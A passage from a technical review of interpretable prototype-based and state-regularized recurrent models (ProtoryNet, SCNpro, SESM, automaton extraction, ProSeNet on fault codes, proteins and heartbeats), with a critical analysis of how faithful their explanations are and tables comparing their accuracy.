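ProtoryNet displays the active prototypes in order, together with a sentiment score for each one. The researchers call this sequence a prototype trajectory. The pruned Yelp model gives the following explanation for a review that it classifies, correctly, as negative:

| Sentence in the review | Active prototype | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| I used to LOVE this place | I love this place | 0.972 |
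| But the service was TERRIBLE | Food was terrible | 0.011 |
| The woman was so slow and put her FINGER in my food | They finally brought my food out and left it… | 0.027 |
| I won't be coming back | I won't be going back | 0.011 |

This is much easier to follow than a list of whole reviews. The user can see that the review starts positively and then turns into a series of complaints. The user can also see that the match wrongly treats "I used to LOVE this place" as praise because it drops "used to", which implies that the customer no longer loves it. If the review had stopped there, the LSTM would have received almost the same input as for the prototype and would very likely have classified the review as positive.

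Hong and colleagues calculate each score by feeding the prototype into the trained model on its own, as if it were a complete review. The 0.011 in the second row is the model's output for the one-sentence review "Food was terrible", and it would be the same wherever that prototype appeared and whatever came before it. The drop from 0.972 to 0.011 is therefore easy to misread as a change in the model's prediction for the whole review after the second sentence.

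The published trajectory shows only what the LSTM receives, translated into sentiment scores one sentence at a time. It doesn't show the LSTM's state, which after the second sentence depends on both matches and their order. Plotting the model's outputs after the first sentence, then after the first two, and so on, would come closer, because it would show how each new sentence changes the prediction.

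### What does the LSTM do with the matches?

The gap matters most when the model is wrong. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, includes a furious review of a car repair shop that ProtoryNet classified as positive. The customer's "Don't go" matched a prototype whose score is 0.005, and a sentence about new problems after an $800 repair matched one whose score is 0.198. The last sentence, "Unbelievable!", matched the prototype "but eh", whose score is 0.683.

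The third match seems to have caused the mistake, and the explanation helps a user find it. But the three scores average 0.30, which is clearly negative. In the LSTM, one mildly positive match still outweighed two very negative ones, perhaps because it came last, and the explanation doesn't show why. ProSeNet's final step, by contrast, is a sum that anyone can check, at least if all the contributions are shown.

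Hong and colleagues tried to explain the LSTM with a second model, a finite automaton fitted afterwards. It is a diagram of states in which each arrow stands for a prototype, so a path through it is a pattern of matches. These patterns were correct for 91.4% of Yelp reviews. The researchers' summary in words is less reliable. They write that the model generally classifies a review as positive once it reaches a high-scoring prototype, and as negative if the first sentence matches a low-scoring one. The "LOVE" review breaks the first rule, because it begins with the highest-scoring prototype and comes out negative. A review of an under-seasoned shrimp dish breaks the second, because it begins with a prototype scoring 0.019, ends with one scoring 0.972 and comes out positive. Rudin warned about this kind of post hoc approximation, which appears here in a model with a built-in explanation.

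The researchers also tried replacing the LSTM with three simpler methods, all of which used the sentiment scores of the active prototypes. The simplest compared the average score with a threshold. The other two were logistic regression, which gives each sentence position its own weight, and a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the scores.

| Data set | Average | Logistic regression | Decision tree | ProtoryNet with LSTM |
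|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 60.2% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Amazon | 55.9% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| Yelp | 80.2% | 82.5% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 50.1% | 67.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Hotels | 89.6% | 90.5% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Steam | 77.1% | 81.5% | 79.0% | 92.4% |

The LSTM beats the best replacement by 3.9 to 10.9 points. Hong and colleagues conclude that the LSTM is necessary, and that a sentiment's position in the text matters as well as its strength. If they are right, a substantial part of ProtoryNet's accuracy comes from a component that the trajectory doesn't explain.

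However, the replacements had less information than the LSTM. They received one sentiment score per sentence, while the LSTM received the identity of the active prototype and its similarity score. For example, "I won't be going back" and "Food was terrible" both have a score of 0.011, so the replacements received the same input for both. The researchers also cut the reviews to ten sentences and padded shorter ones with their average score, because regression and decision trees need inputs of a fixed length. In a long film review, the verdict may well come after the tenth sentence. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of order from the value of the missing information.

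The results for the average also look suspicious. For a one-sentence review, the sentiment score of the active prototype should be almost identical to ProtoryNet's own output, so comparing it with 0.5 should give nearly the same accuracy. About two thirds of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews have fewer than 25 words, and many of these are probably a single sentence. Yet the average reached only 50.1% accuracy on that dataset, 38 points below ProtoryNet. A badly chosen threshold could be one reason.

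A fairer test would give the simple models the full list of active prototypes for the review. Shuffling the sentences before they reach the LSTM would show directly how much it relies on their order. Some evidence suggests that a recurrent network isn't needed for this level of accuracy. ProtoLens, Wei and Zhu's model, matches phrases within sentences and combines the similarity scores with logistic regression, using one fixed weight per prototype. It reached 90.3% on IMDB, 93.7% on Amazon, 96.2% on Yelp, 96.3% on hotels and 93.1% on Steam. The paper reports a clear lead over ProtoryNet, but its figures for ProtoryNet match the frozen version. Compared with the fine-tuned version, ProtoLens is ahead on three data sets, level on Yelp and behind on IMDB. ProtoLens uses a different pretrained encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the LSTM either, but it makes the LSTM look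 less essential than the replacement experiment suggests.

### Matching short segments with a convolutional network

A sentence can also be too large a unit. The pizza review that ProSeNet classified contains praise and a complaint in one sentence, so ProtoryNet would match all of it to one prototype. Heart traces and proteins have no sentences. Hong and colleagues note that someone must define meaningful pieces of other data before applying ProtoryNet to it.

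In *Interpreting Convolutional Sequence Model by Learning Local Prototypes with Adaptation Regularization*, Ni, Chen and colleagues (2021) replaced the recurrent network with a convolutional one. Their model, SCNpro, slides a small window along the sequence and turns the contents of each window into a vector. For reviews, the windows cover three, four or five words, so a 40-word review contains 38 windows of three words, 37 of four and 36 of five.

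An ordinary convolutional classifier takes the highest value of each feature across all the windows, which mixes information from different places. SCNpro keeps the window vectors separate. It compares each one, z_t, with each prototype and then keeps the best match for that prototype:

s_j = the highest value of exp(−‖p_j − z_t‖²) over all positions t

The position t with the highest value is where the text matched. The model then turns the similarity scores into probabilities the same way ProSeNet does. Each window size has its own prototypes, because vectors from windows of different sizes aren't comparable.

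One of the examples by Ni and colleagues is a Yelp review that begins "this place is terrible" and later mentions that the girl at the register was nice. The model classifies it as negative and displays three matches:

| Segment in the review | Prototype | Similarity score | Weight for "negative" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is terrible . | absolutely terrible . | 0.99 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
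| very disappointed . | is the worst | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| was nice but the | good. but the | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The third prototype also has a weight of 0.10 for "positive", which adds about 0.10 to that class's score. If no other prototypes contributed, the probability of "negative" would be about 97%.

The location is more trustworthy in a convolutional model than in a recurrent one. With a single convolutional layer, the vector for "is terrible ." depends only on those three tokens, so the highlighted words are the whole source of the match. An LSTM's hidden state at the same point would also contain information from all the earlier tokens. Stacking convolutional layers weakens this advantage by widening the window. With l layers of width w, each vector covers l(w − 1) + 1 tokens, so three layers of width 3 cover seven tokens.

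Matching short segments loses context. In "nothing here is terrible .", the last three tokens would produce the same vector and the same score of 0.99. A longer window might include "nothing", but only if the word is close enough. Taking the best match also discards order and repetition, so a review containing "is terrible" once gets the same score for that prototype as one containing it five times. The segment "was nice but the" stops just before the complaint it introduces. The model has learned that complaints usually follow such phrases, but it would treat "the food was nice but the dessert was even better" in much the same way.

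ProSeNet's explanations for the same data were far longer. For a review that begins "absolutely fantastic !", SCNpro matched those words to "was awesome !". ProSeNet listed three prototypes of around 30 words each, about tacos, a rice bowl, and a family day out with an arcade, all with similarity scores of 0.95 or more. Ni and colleagues had used ProSeNet's simplification step, but it tends to remove only marginal words, because the shortened text's embedding must stay close to the full sequence's. On two sets of heart traces, the simplified prototypes still covered 78% and 87% of the original signals.

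This accuracy comparison is fairer than ProtoryNet's because none of the models had a pretrained encoder and all learned their word vectors from scratch. The data were more than a million reviews each from Yelp and Amazon, all 30 to 50 tokens long.

| Model | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five classes | Amazon, two classes | Amazon, five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.4% | 70.4% | 94.2% | 70.0% |
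| ProSeNet | 96.4% | 68.9% | 94.0% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 95.7% | 70.4% | 92.8% | 68.1% |
| SCNpro | 95.2% | 70.0% | 92.1% | 67.3% |

SCNpro is behind ProSeNet on three of the four tasks and ahead on one, by at most two points each time. So on reviews of this length, matching smaller pieces made explanations more precise but didn't make the model more accurate. This adds to the suspicion that much of ProtoryNet's lead comes from its encoder. On non-text data, SCNpro did better than ProSeNet, with 97.4% and 96.4% on the two sets of heart traces (against 95.9% and 94.5%) and 97.1% on proteins (against 96.0%).

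SCNpro's training terms resemble ProSeNet's, but each prototype belongs to a class from the start, and both training and projection match it only with segments from that class. When Ni and colleagues removed the term that pulls prototypes towards real segments, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 73.3% on one set of heart traces and from 97.1% to 76.0% on proteins. Without this term, prototypes can end up far from any real segment, and projection then moves them a long way and disrupts the classification. Chen and colleagues had proved for ProtoPNet that small moves are harmless under certain conditions.

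### Selecting the words before encoding them

A window can cover only neighbouring words, but the evidence for a label may be spread out. *Learning to Select Prototypical Parts for Interpretable Sequential Data Modeling* (Zhang, Gao and Ma, 2022) presents SESM (self-explaining selective model), which can pick words from anywhere in the text. Each of its several selectors, called heads, assigns every word a 1 (keep) or a 0 (discard). The words a head keeps form one part, which can include both the first and last words of a review.

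The heads use a form of attention that compares all pairs of words and then reduces the result to one number per word. A function called Gumbel-Sigmoid turns these numbers into near-binary choices while still allowing gradient-based training. The model then encodes each selection separately and adds up the results:

output vector = p_1 c_1 + p_2 c_2 + … + p_H c_H

Here H is the number of heads, c_h is the embedding of the words that head h selected, and p_h is a positive weight. A final network classifies the output vector. The encoder can be an LSTM or any other sequence model.

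SESM is appealing mainly because it selects words before encoding them, so its encoder, unlike ProSeNet's, receives only the selected words. Zhang and colleagues say that this completely eliminates the effect of the discarded words.

That is true of each embedding but not of the model as a whole. The words each head selects depend on the entire text, and so do the weights, which a separate convolutional network computes. A discarded word can therefore still change the prediction by changing which words the heads keep or how much each part counts. In principle, a head could learn to select a neutral word such as "the" only when the rest of the review is negative. Selecting "the" would then indicate a negative review, and the explanation would make no sense to a reader.

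SESM also uses the word "prototype" more loosely than the other models. Its "prototypical parts" are pieces of the input itself, and it stores no reference cases and computes no similarity scores. To show the user comparable cases, Zhang and colleagues collect training examples in which the same head made a strong selection. These examples illustrate what the head tends to pick, but unlike ProSeNet's prototypes, they are not used to calculate the prediction.

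Three additional training terms are meant to keep the selections readable:

- The diversity term penalises pairs of heads that choose nearly the same words.
- The stability term makes the selections of a given head have similar embeddings across different inputs, so that each head stands for one concept.
- The locality term penalises heads for selecting too many words. Without it, some heads occasionally took the whole text and others took nothing.

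The diversity term is weak. It penalizes two heads only when the squared distance between their lists of ones and zeros, which equals the number of words on which they disagree, is below 2. Two heads that keep the same ten words and differ on two others incur no penalty. If the stability term worked perfectly, each head's embeddings would point in the same direction for every input, and inputs would differ only in the lengths of the vectors and in the weights. The convolutional network that sets the weights would then do much of the classifying, and the model gives no explanation of how that network sets them. In practice, the stability term competes with the other terms, so the trained model may tend toward this without reaching it.

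Zhang and colleagues tested SESM on Yelp reviews of under 25 words and on SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They built their own version of ProSeNet from rgmyr's code and also included SelfExplain, which uses a grammatical parser to split sentences into phrases. They could not include SCNpro because its code was not public.

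| Model | Yelp, two classes | Yelp, five classes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3% | 70.4% | 78.6% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 95.7% | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| ProSeNet | 95.7% | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| SelfExplain | 95.1% | 68.9% | 72.8% |
| SESM | 94.9% | 69.5% | 80.3% |

SESM is slightly less accurate than the other models on two-class Yelp and about as accurate as ProSeNet on five classes. These reviews are so short that little is lost by using whole texts as prototypes. SESM's accuracy is also close to the LSTM's on heartbeat and protein data, and it does better than the other interpretable models on a deletion test.

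SESM's one clear advantage over ProSeNet is on SNLI, where it scores 6.2 points higher. A single word often decides whether two sentences contradict each other, and a comparison of whole sentences may miss it. But SESM's explanation is also less complete on this task. SESM produces one vector for each sentence, and the final network passes both vectors, their difference and their product through two further layers. The selected words and their weights show how the model built each sentence's vector, but not how it used the two vectors to predict "contradiction".

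## Can prototypes be built into the recurrent state itself?

ProSeNet compares a recurrent network's last state with its prototypes, and ProtoryNet feeds prototype matches into an LSTM. Neither model explains how the recurrent network gets from one step to the next. After every step, a state-regularized recurrent network compares its hidden state with a small set of learned vectors, called centroids, and replaces it with one of them or with a mixture. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang and Niepert, 2019) introduced this design. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) tested more variants and used the centroids to explain individual predictions.

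If a network has only ten possible states, it should be possible to list how each input moves it between them. Such a list could describe everything the network stores from earlier inputs, which would explain its behavior much better than pointing to a similar review.

### Replacing the hidden state with a centroid

A state-regularized network computes a new hidden state in the usual way but treats it as a provisional vector, u_t. It calculates the dot product of u_t with each of its k centroids, s_1 to s_k, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A softmax then turns these scores into probabilities:

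α_i = exp((u_t · s_i) / τ) / (exp((u_t · s_1) / τ) + … + exp((u_t · s_k) / τ))

The constant τ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest score dominates. Suppose that three centroids have scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Centroid 1 | Centroid 2 | Centroid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |

Dividing by 0.25 turns the scores into 8, 4 and 0, so the gaps between them become four times as large. As the temperature approaches zero, the top centroid's probability approaches 1.

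There are two main ways to get the new hidden state from these probabilities. With hard assignment, the network picks a single centroid, either at random according to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. With a mixture, it takes the weighted average:

h_t = α_1 s_1 + α_2 s_2 + … + α_k s_k

At a temperature of 1, the new state in the example is 66.5% centroid 1, 24.5% centroid 2 and 9% centroid 3. Gradient-based training can't handle a hard choice, so Wang and Niepert used mixtures at this temperature in their experiments. Wang and colleagues also tried two approximations of hard assignment. One uses a very low temperature, and the other, Gumbel softmax, adds random noise to the scores first.

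The network learns its centroids along with its other weights by reducing its prediction error. Unlike ProSeNet, it has no training terms for diversity or closeness to real data and no projection, so a centroid need not correspond to anything in the training data. The highest-scoring centroid isn't always the nearest, because a dot product also grows with the length of the vectors. Wang and Niepert mention Euclidean distance as an alternative.

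### Reading a finite automaton off the network

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Some of the states are accepting states, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. A regular language is a set of strings for which some finite automaton accepts every string in the set and no others.

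Researchers often test recurrent networks on the seven Tomita grammars, which are regular languages made up of 0s and 1s. Tomita 1 contains the strings without any 0s. Its automaton needs only two states:

| Current state | Next state after a 1 | Next state after a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A: no 0 so far (accepting) | A | B |
| B: at least one 0 (rejecting) | B | B |

The automaton starts in state A. For the string 1101 it passes through A, A, B and B, so it rejects the string.

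Wang and Niepert get a table like this from a trained network in three steps:

1. They run the training strings through the network and note the most likely centroid after each symbol.
2. They count how often each combination of centroid and symbol leads to each next centroid.
3. They keep the most frequent next centroid for each combination and discard the rest.

For example, if reading a 1 at centroid 4 led back to centroid 4 in 990 cases and to centroid 7 in 10, the table would list only the transition to centroid 4. On Tomita 1, a GRU with ten centroids used no more of them than the smallest correct automaton has states.

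The automaton fully describes how the network moves between states when the hidden state is the only thing passed from one step to the next, as in a GRU, and the assignment to centroids is hard. The next state can then depend only on the current centroid and the next symbol, because the network has no other information about the past. Wang and Niepert prove that such a network is equivalent to a finite automaton. The automaton is probabilistic if the network picks centroids at random, and deterministic in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

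With 50 centroids and two symbols, there are only 100 combinations, so anyone could compute the whole table without using any training strings. The table and the label the network assigns to each final state would be enough to predict the output for every possible string, though they wouldn't explain how the weights produce each transition.

This equivalence fails when hidden states are mixtures of centroids. One state might be 83% centroid 1 and 16% centroid 2, and another 83% centroid 1 and 16% centroid 3. The extraction procedure treats both as centroid 1, but they are different vectors, and the same symbol could send them to different states. These percentages are the average highest and second-highest probabilities that Wang and Niepert found in an LSTM trained on balanced parentheses. On Tomita 1 the probabilities were much more concentrated, and the GRU behaved almost exactly like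 an automaton even at a temperature of 1.

An ordinary GRU with 100 units learned the easier Tomita grammars (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7) perfectly within an hour. Wang and Niepert then trained state-regularized GRUs with 50 centroids on these five grammars and extracted the correct automaton with the fewest possible states for each. The extracted automata were wrong for Tomita 5, which requires even numbers of both 0s and 1s, and for Tomita 6, where the difference between the two counts must be a multiple of 3. On these two grammars, the network reached 97.2% training accuracy and 96.8% validation accuracy.

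However, a network with 96.8% accuracy hasn't learned the grammar exactly, so an automaton that matched the network perfectly would also misclassify some strings. The failures on Tomita 5 and 6 could mean that the extraction went wrong or that it captured the network's mistakes. Counting how often the automaton and the network agree on the same strings would settle this, but neither paper reports that figure. The evidence for a close match therefore comes from the proof and the five grammars that the network learned.

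### Extracting an automaton after training

Researchers have extracted automata from ordinary recurrent networks since the early 1990s. The usual method collects the hidden states of a trained network and clusters them with an algorithm such as k-means. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and the network's moves between clusters become the transitions. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically.

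The method can never find the correct automaton if it uses fewer clusters than that automaton has states, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out. Hidden states that should be separate then share a cluster, and the same symbol seems to lead from it to different clusters. Too many clusters are less of a problem because the merging step removes the surplus. State-regularized networks need no separate clustering, but the developer still has to provide enough centroids.

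An ordinary network's clusters may also fail to stay separate on longer strings. In *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth trained small networks on strings of at most 10 to 20 symbols. The hidden states formed clear clusters, and the automata extracted from them were correct. But in 14 of 15 networks, the clusters merged on sufficiently long strings until they were indistinguishable. The extracted automaton would still classify those strings correctly, but the network it was supposed to explain did not.

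Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a particular string belongs to the language, and the network can answer it by classifying the string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, for a string it misclassifies. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

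Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately, by comparing the proposed automaton with a rough clustering of the network's hidden states. The clustering starts as a single cluster. If two strings lead to the same cluster but to different states of the proposed automaton, some continuation must make the automaton accept one string and reject the other. The method adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either extended string, L* receives that string as a counterexample and revises its proposal. If the network agrees on both, the cluster was too coarse, and the method splits it in two.

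This procedure adds a state to the automaton only when the network's behaviour on some actual input requires it. It also works on ordinary LSTMs and GRUs without retraining them. But it can't guarantee that the final automaton matches the network, and for some networks the automaton can grow to more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limit the procedure's running time or the automaton's size. Some networks with 100% accuracy on both training and test data had not learned the intended language, and the method found strings that they misclassified.

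Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared clustering with L* on 3,600 networks. The methods performed similarly on Tomita grammars that the networks had learned perfectly. The researchers also stopped training some networks early, at about 85% to 90% accuracy. L* extracted automata with more than 100 states from these networks for Tomita 5 and 6, which need only four and three states respectively, while clustering stayed close to the correct number. They conclude that clustering is more stable, though Giles helped to develop the clustering method in the 1990s.

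The smaller automata are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, because a partly trained network makes irregular mistakes that an automaton may need many states to reproduce. The results on nested brackets are stronger evidence against L*. The automata L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs often classified less than 50% of the test strings correctly, which is worse than guessing. They can't have matched the networks unless the networks were equally inaccurate.

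*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) extends the clustering approach to transducers, which produce output symbols as they read the input. It treats each pair of input and output symbols as a single symbol, so the transducer becomes an ordinary automaton that accepts or rejects sequences of pairs.

### Earlier networks with discrete states

Building discrete states into the network during training also dates from the 1990s. After finding that clusters merged, Zeng and colleagues rounded every hidden unit's value to 0.2 or 0.8 before passing it to the next step. They trained the network with this rounding because adding a similar step only after training had reduced accuracy on the training strings from 100% to 85%. Training took about 30% longer, but the states stayed separate on strings of any length. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for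 Finite State Machine Induction*, replaced each hidden state with a mixture of learned centres, much as Wang and Niepert did a quarter of a century later. As the training error fell, each mixture gradually moved towards a single centre, so the trained network had nearly discrete states. It made fewer mistakes on the Tomita grammars than networks with rigid rounding, clustering after training or no clustering.

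Recurrent self-organizing maps are related models that learn without labels. *Self-Organizing Maps for Time Series* (Hammer, Micheli and colleagues, 2005) describes the merge version, in which each unit stores a prototype of the current input and a prototype of its context. At each step, the model selects the unit whose prototypes best match the current input and context, then blends those two prototypes to form the next context. With equal blending, the context prototype approaches an average of past inputs that gives the previous input a weight of a half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. People can compare the input prototype directly with real inputs, but the context prototype is harder to interpret because it combines many inputs. In the recursive version, the context is the activity of every unit in the map, which is even harder to interpret. Merge maps can represent any finite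 automaton if the alphabet is finite, though their usual training method may not find that representation.

### When the memory moves to the cell state

A finite automaton can't recognise all strings of balanced parentheses, because it would have to keep track of how many are open, and this number has no upper limit. A pushdown automaton can, because it has a stack, a form of memory that grows as needed. In an LSTM, the cell state could play a similar role. Wang and Niepert expected that restricting the hidden state to a few centroids would make the LSTM rely on the cell state for memory. They also tried peephole connections, which feed the cell state into the LSTM's gates.

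They trained the networks on strings with up to five levels of nesting, mixed with ordinary letters, and tested them on deeper ones. These are the error rates with five centroids:

| Training strings | Test depth | Maximum length | LSTM | State-regularized LSTM | State-regularized LSTM with peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,286 | 1–10 | 100 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| 22,286 | 10–20 | 100 | 33.4% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
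| 22,286 | 20 | 1,000 | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,008 | 1–10 | 100 | 6.8% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| 1,008 | 10–20 | 100 | 47.2% | 34.7% | 18.9% |
| 1,008 | 20 | 1,000 | 51.9% | 50.8% | 38.0% |

The version with peepholes is by far the best, and with enough training data it handles strings four times as deep as any it was trained on. Wang and Niepert write that the version without peepholes also handles longer and deeper strings better than the plain LSTM. With the large training set, though, the version without peepholes is worse than the plain LSTM on the shallower strings and no better at depth 20.

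A second experiment shows what peepholes do for an ordinary LSTM, which the table doesn't. The models were trained to recognise palindromes using strings of at most 25 symbols. On test strings of up to 100 symbols, the plain LSTM had an error rate of 31.2%. Peepholes alone reduced it to 28.4% and centroids alone to 28.0%, while the two together reduced it to 10.5%. So centroids seem to help much more when the gates can use the cell state.

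This success makes the automaton a worse explanation. On balanced parentheses, the network with peepholes mostly used two centroids, one for accepting and one for rejecting, however many it had. It is in the rejecting state after both "(" and "((". A ")" then moves it to the accepting state in the first case but not in the second, where one parenthesis is still open. The same state and symbol therefore lead to different next states, and the extraction procedure would keep only the more frequent one.

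The cell state holds the missing information. When Wang and Niepert plotted the states of a state-regularized network with ten units, one number in the cell state cleanly followed the depth of nesting. The plain LSTM kept its count mainly in the hidden state, where the values drifted over time. State regularization therefore made the network easier to understand, but only for someone who looked at the cell state.

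### Centroids in film reviews

Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on IMDB film reviews and on images of handwritten digits, which the network read as a sequence of 784 pixels. They used ten centroids for the reviews and 100 for the digits. The error rates show how much the type of assignment matters:

| Model | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3% | 1.5% |
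| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, mixture | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, low temperature | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| State-regularized LSTM with peepholes, Gumbel softmax | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The mixture version was more accurate than the ordinary LSTMs, while both approximations of hard assignment were less accurate. On the 25,000 test reviews, switching from a mixture to a low temperature added about 475 errors. State-regularized GRUs, which have no cell state, did worse still. Their error rate was 13.6%, apparently on the reviews, since they failed to converge on the digits. Wang and colleagues' claim that state regularization makes networks more interpretable without sacrificing accuracy holds for the mixture version with a cell state, but an automaton can't fully describe that version. On these tasks, accuracy fell as the networks came closer to being fully describable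 by an automaton.

To show what a centroid means, Wang and Niepert list the words with the highest average probability of leading to it. These are four of the ten centroids from a model trained on the reviews:

| Centroid | Top five words | Average probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | worst, bad, pointless, boring, poorly | all 1.0 |
| 8 | 10, best, loved, 8, highly | 0.987 to 0.994 |
| 5 | not, never, might, at, had | 0.962 to 0.997 |
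| 4 | jean, bug, mind, start, league | 0.386 to 0.449 |

Centroid 3 is clearly negative and centroid 8 is clearly positive. The terms "10" and "8" presumably come from ratings. Centroid 5 mixes negations with unrelated words, and centroid 4 has no obvious meaning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited number of centroids are meaningful.

The high probabilities also suggest that the hidden state retains very little information about earlier words. An average of 1.0 means that "worst" leads to centroid 3 practically every time, whatever came before it. The hidden state after "worst" is therefore nearly the same in every review, so the network has to store information about the earlier text in the cell state. In a related test, Wang and Niepert found that a two-layer model made fewer errors when the final classifier received only the last cell state than when it received only the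 last hidden state. The sequence of centroids shows how the network sorts individual words, but most of the information about the review as a whole seems to be in the cell state.

Centroids are also harder to interpret than training examples. A user can judge whether a ProSeNet prototype resembles the new review, but a centroid in the film review model is a list of 256 numbers. The researchers summarize each centroid with a word list after training, but the network doesn't use that list to make predictions. The word list also leaves out the previous state, which can affect the next one.

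In a small automaton, a state's meaning is clear from its transitions. State B of Tomita 1 means "at least one 0", and two cells of the transition table show this. This doesn't work for ordinary text because the table is too large to read. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 20 centroids and a vocabulary of 10,003 words to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and its full transition table would have about 200,000 cells.

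For individual reviews, Wang and colleagues highlight each word according to its probability of leading to the positive or negative centroid. In one negative review, the highlighted words include "no", "stupid", "worse" and "skip". The highlighting is easy to understand, but much like an attention heat map, it gives the user no similar case to compare. A developer could show real text for each centroid by finding the training review whose hidden state comes closest to it at any word, then displaying the review up to that word. But if the hidden state depends almost entirely on the last word, most of the displayed text would be irrelevant to the match.

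## What do prototypes show for signals, event logs and proteins?

Ming and Qu tested ProSeNet on engine fault codes, strings of amino acids and heartbeats. A prototype still identifies the known case that the model matched, but few people can judge whether such a match makes sense, so the user may need an expert. With text, anyone who reads English can judge whether "service is really slow" resembles a new complaint about a restaurant.

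### Vehicle fault logs

Cars store a standard five-character code for each fault they detect. Ming and Qu used about 12,000 histories of these codes to train and test ProSeNet, with an LSTM encoder and 100 prototypes. The task was to predict which of 92 common faults a vehicle would develop later.

ProSeNet and an ordinary LSTM predicted faults almost equally well. ProSeNet's five highest-ranked faults included 47.3% of those that occurred, compared with 47.9% for the LSTM. On mean average precision, which also depends on how high the correct faults are ranked, ProSeNet scored 0.759 and the LSTM 0.751.

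However, the average history contained only 2.31 events, so the models had very little order to learn from. A simple classifier that ignores order might have done as well, but Ming and Qu didn't test one. The study is therefore weak evidence about long event logs.

In one example, a car had repeatedly logged engine misfires (codes beginning with P030) and P0420, which concerns the catalytic converter. ProSeNet predicted a 17% risk of P2187, a fuel system fault new to the car. The explanation listed three prototypes that matched different aspects of the car's history and all pointed to P2187. Readers can see that the codes match, but they need a mechanic's knowledge to judge whether the earlier faults plausibly lead to P2187.

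The arithmetic is also harder to follow than it was for reviews. A car can develop several faults, so Ming and Qu replaced the softmax function with a sigmoid, which gives each fault its own probability:

probability of fault c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. ProSeNet's weights and similarity scores are never negative, so the published formula for z_c can't produce a risk below 50%. A risk of 17% corresponds to a score of about −1.6. The model presumably adds a negative constant for each fault, and a user would need to know that constant to check how the three prototypes lead to 17%.

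### Protein families

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Proteins in the same family descend from a common ancestor and typically have similar functions. Ming and Qu trained ProSeNet to predict a protein's family, using about 62,000 sequences from the 100 largest families in UniProtKB, a database of manually reviewed proteins. The model had a bidirectional LSTM and 200 prototypes. Its average accuracy over ten train-test splits was 97.0%, compared with 97.4% for a bidirectional LSTM alone and 96.7% for a convolutional network.

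The prototype for one family of ribosomal proteins is 66 letters long. The closest test protein, with a similarity score of 0.98, shares an unbroken run of 15 letters with it (IARIKTILRERELGI). But visible overlap doesn't reliably predict the score. Another test protein shares a run of 14 letters with the prototype and scores 0.95, while one that shares only short fragments scores 0.96. The strings alone don't show whether the encoder has learned which amino acids can replace each other without changing the protein much, or something with no biological meaning.

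Zhang and colleagues, who developed SESM, later tested ProSeNet on a different collection, the Protein Data Bank. It reached 48.9%, compared with 52.6% for an LSTM, 53.8% for a convolutional network and 52.6% for SESM. The ordinary LSTM did almost as badly as ProSeNet, so most of the drop from ProSeNet's earlier 97.0% must come from the data and not from the prototypes. The two databases contain different proteins and family labels. Zhang and colleagues also used their own reimplementation of ProSeNet.

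Comparing the models within each experiment is fairer. ProSeNet was 0.4 points behind the bidirectional LSTM in the original study and 3.7 points behind the LSTM in the rerun. The wider gap could mean that prototypes work less well when the classes are hard to separate, or that the reimplementation is worse than the original.

### Heartbeats

For their third study, Ming and Qu used the MIT-BIH collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They cut the recordings into single heartbeats and trained ProSeNet to sort them into five groups. The encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, and 23 of the 30 initial prototypes had substantial weights after training. Zhang and colleagues repeated the task with their version.

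| Experiment | Model | Accuracy | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ProSeNet | 97.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Original | Bidirectional LSTM | 98.0% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Original | Convolutional network | 97.5% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Rerun | ProSeNet | 97.8% | 93.8% | 84.4% |
| Rerun | LSTM | 98.5% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Rerun | Convolutional network | 98.4% | 93.1% | 90.0% |
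| Rerun | SESM | 98.2% | 93.1% | 89.3% |
| Rerun | SESM with class weights | 98.7% | 93.2% | 92.1% |

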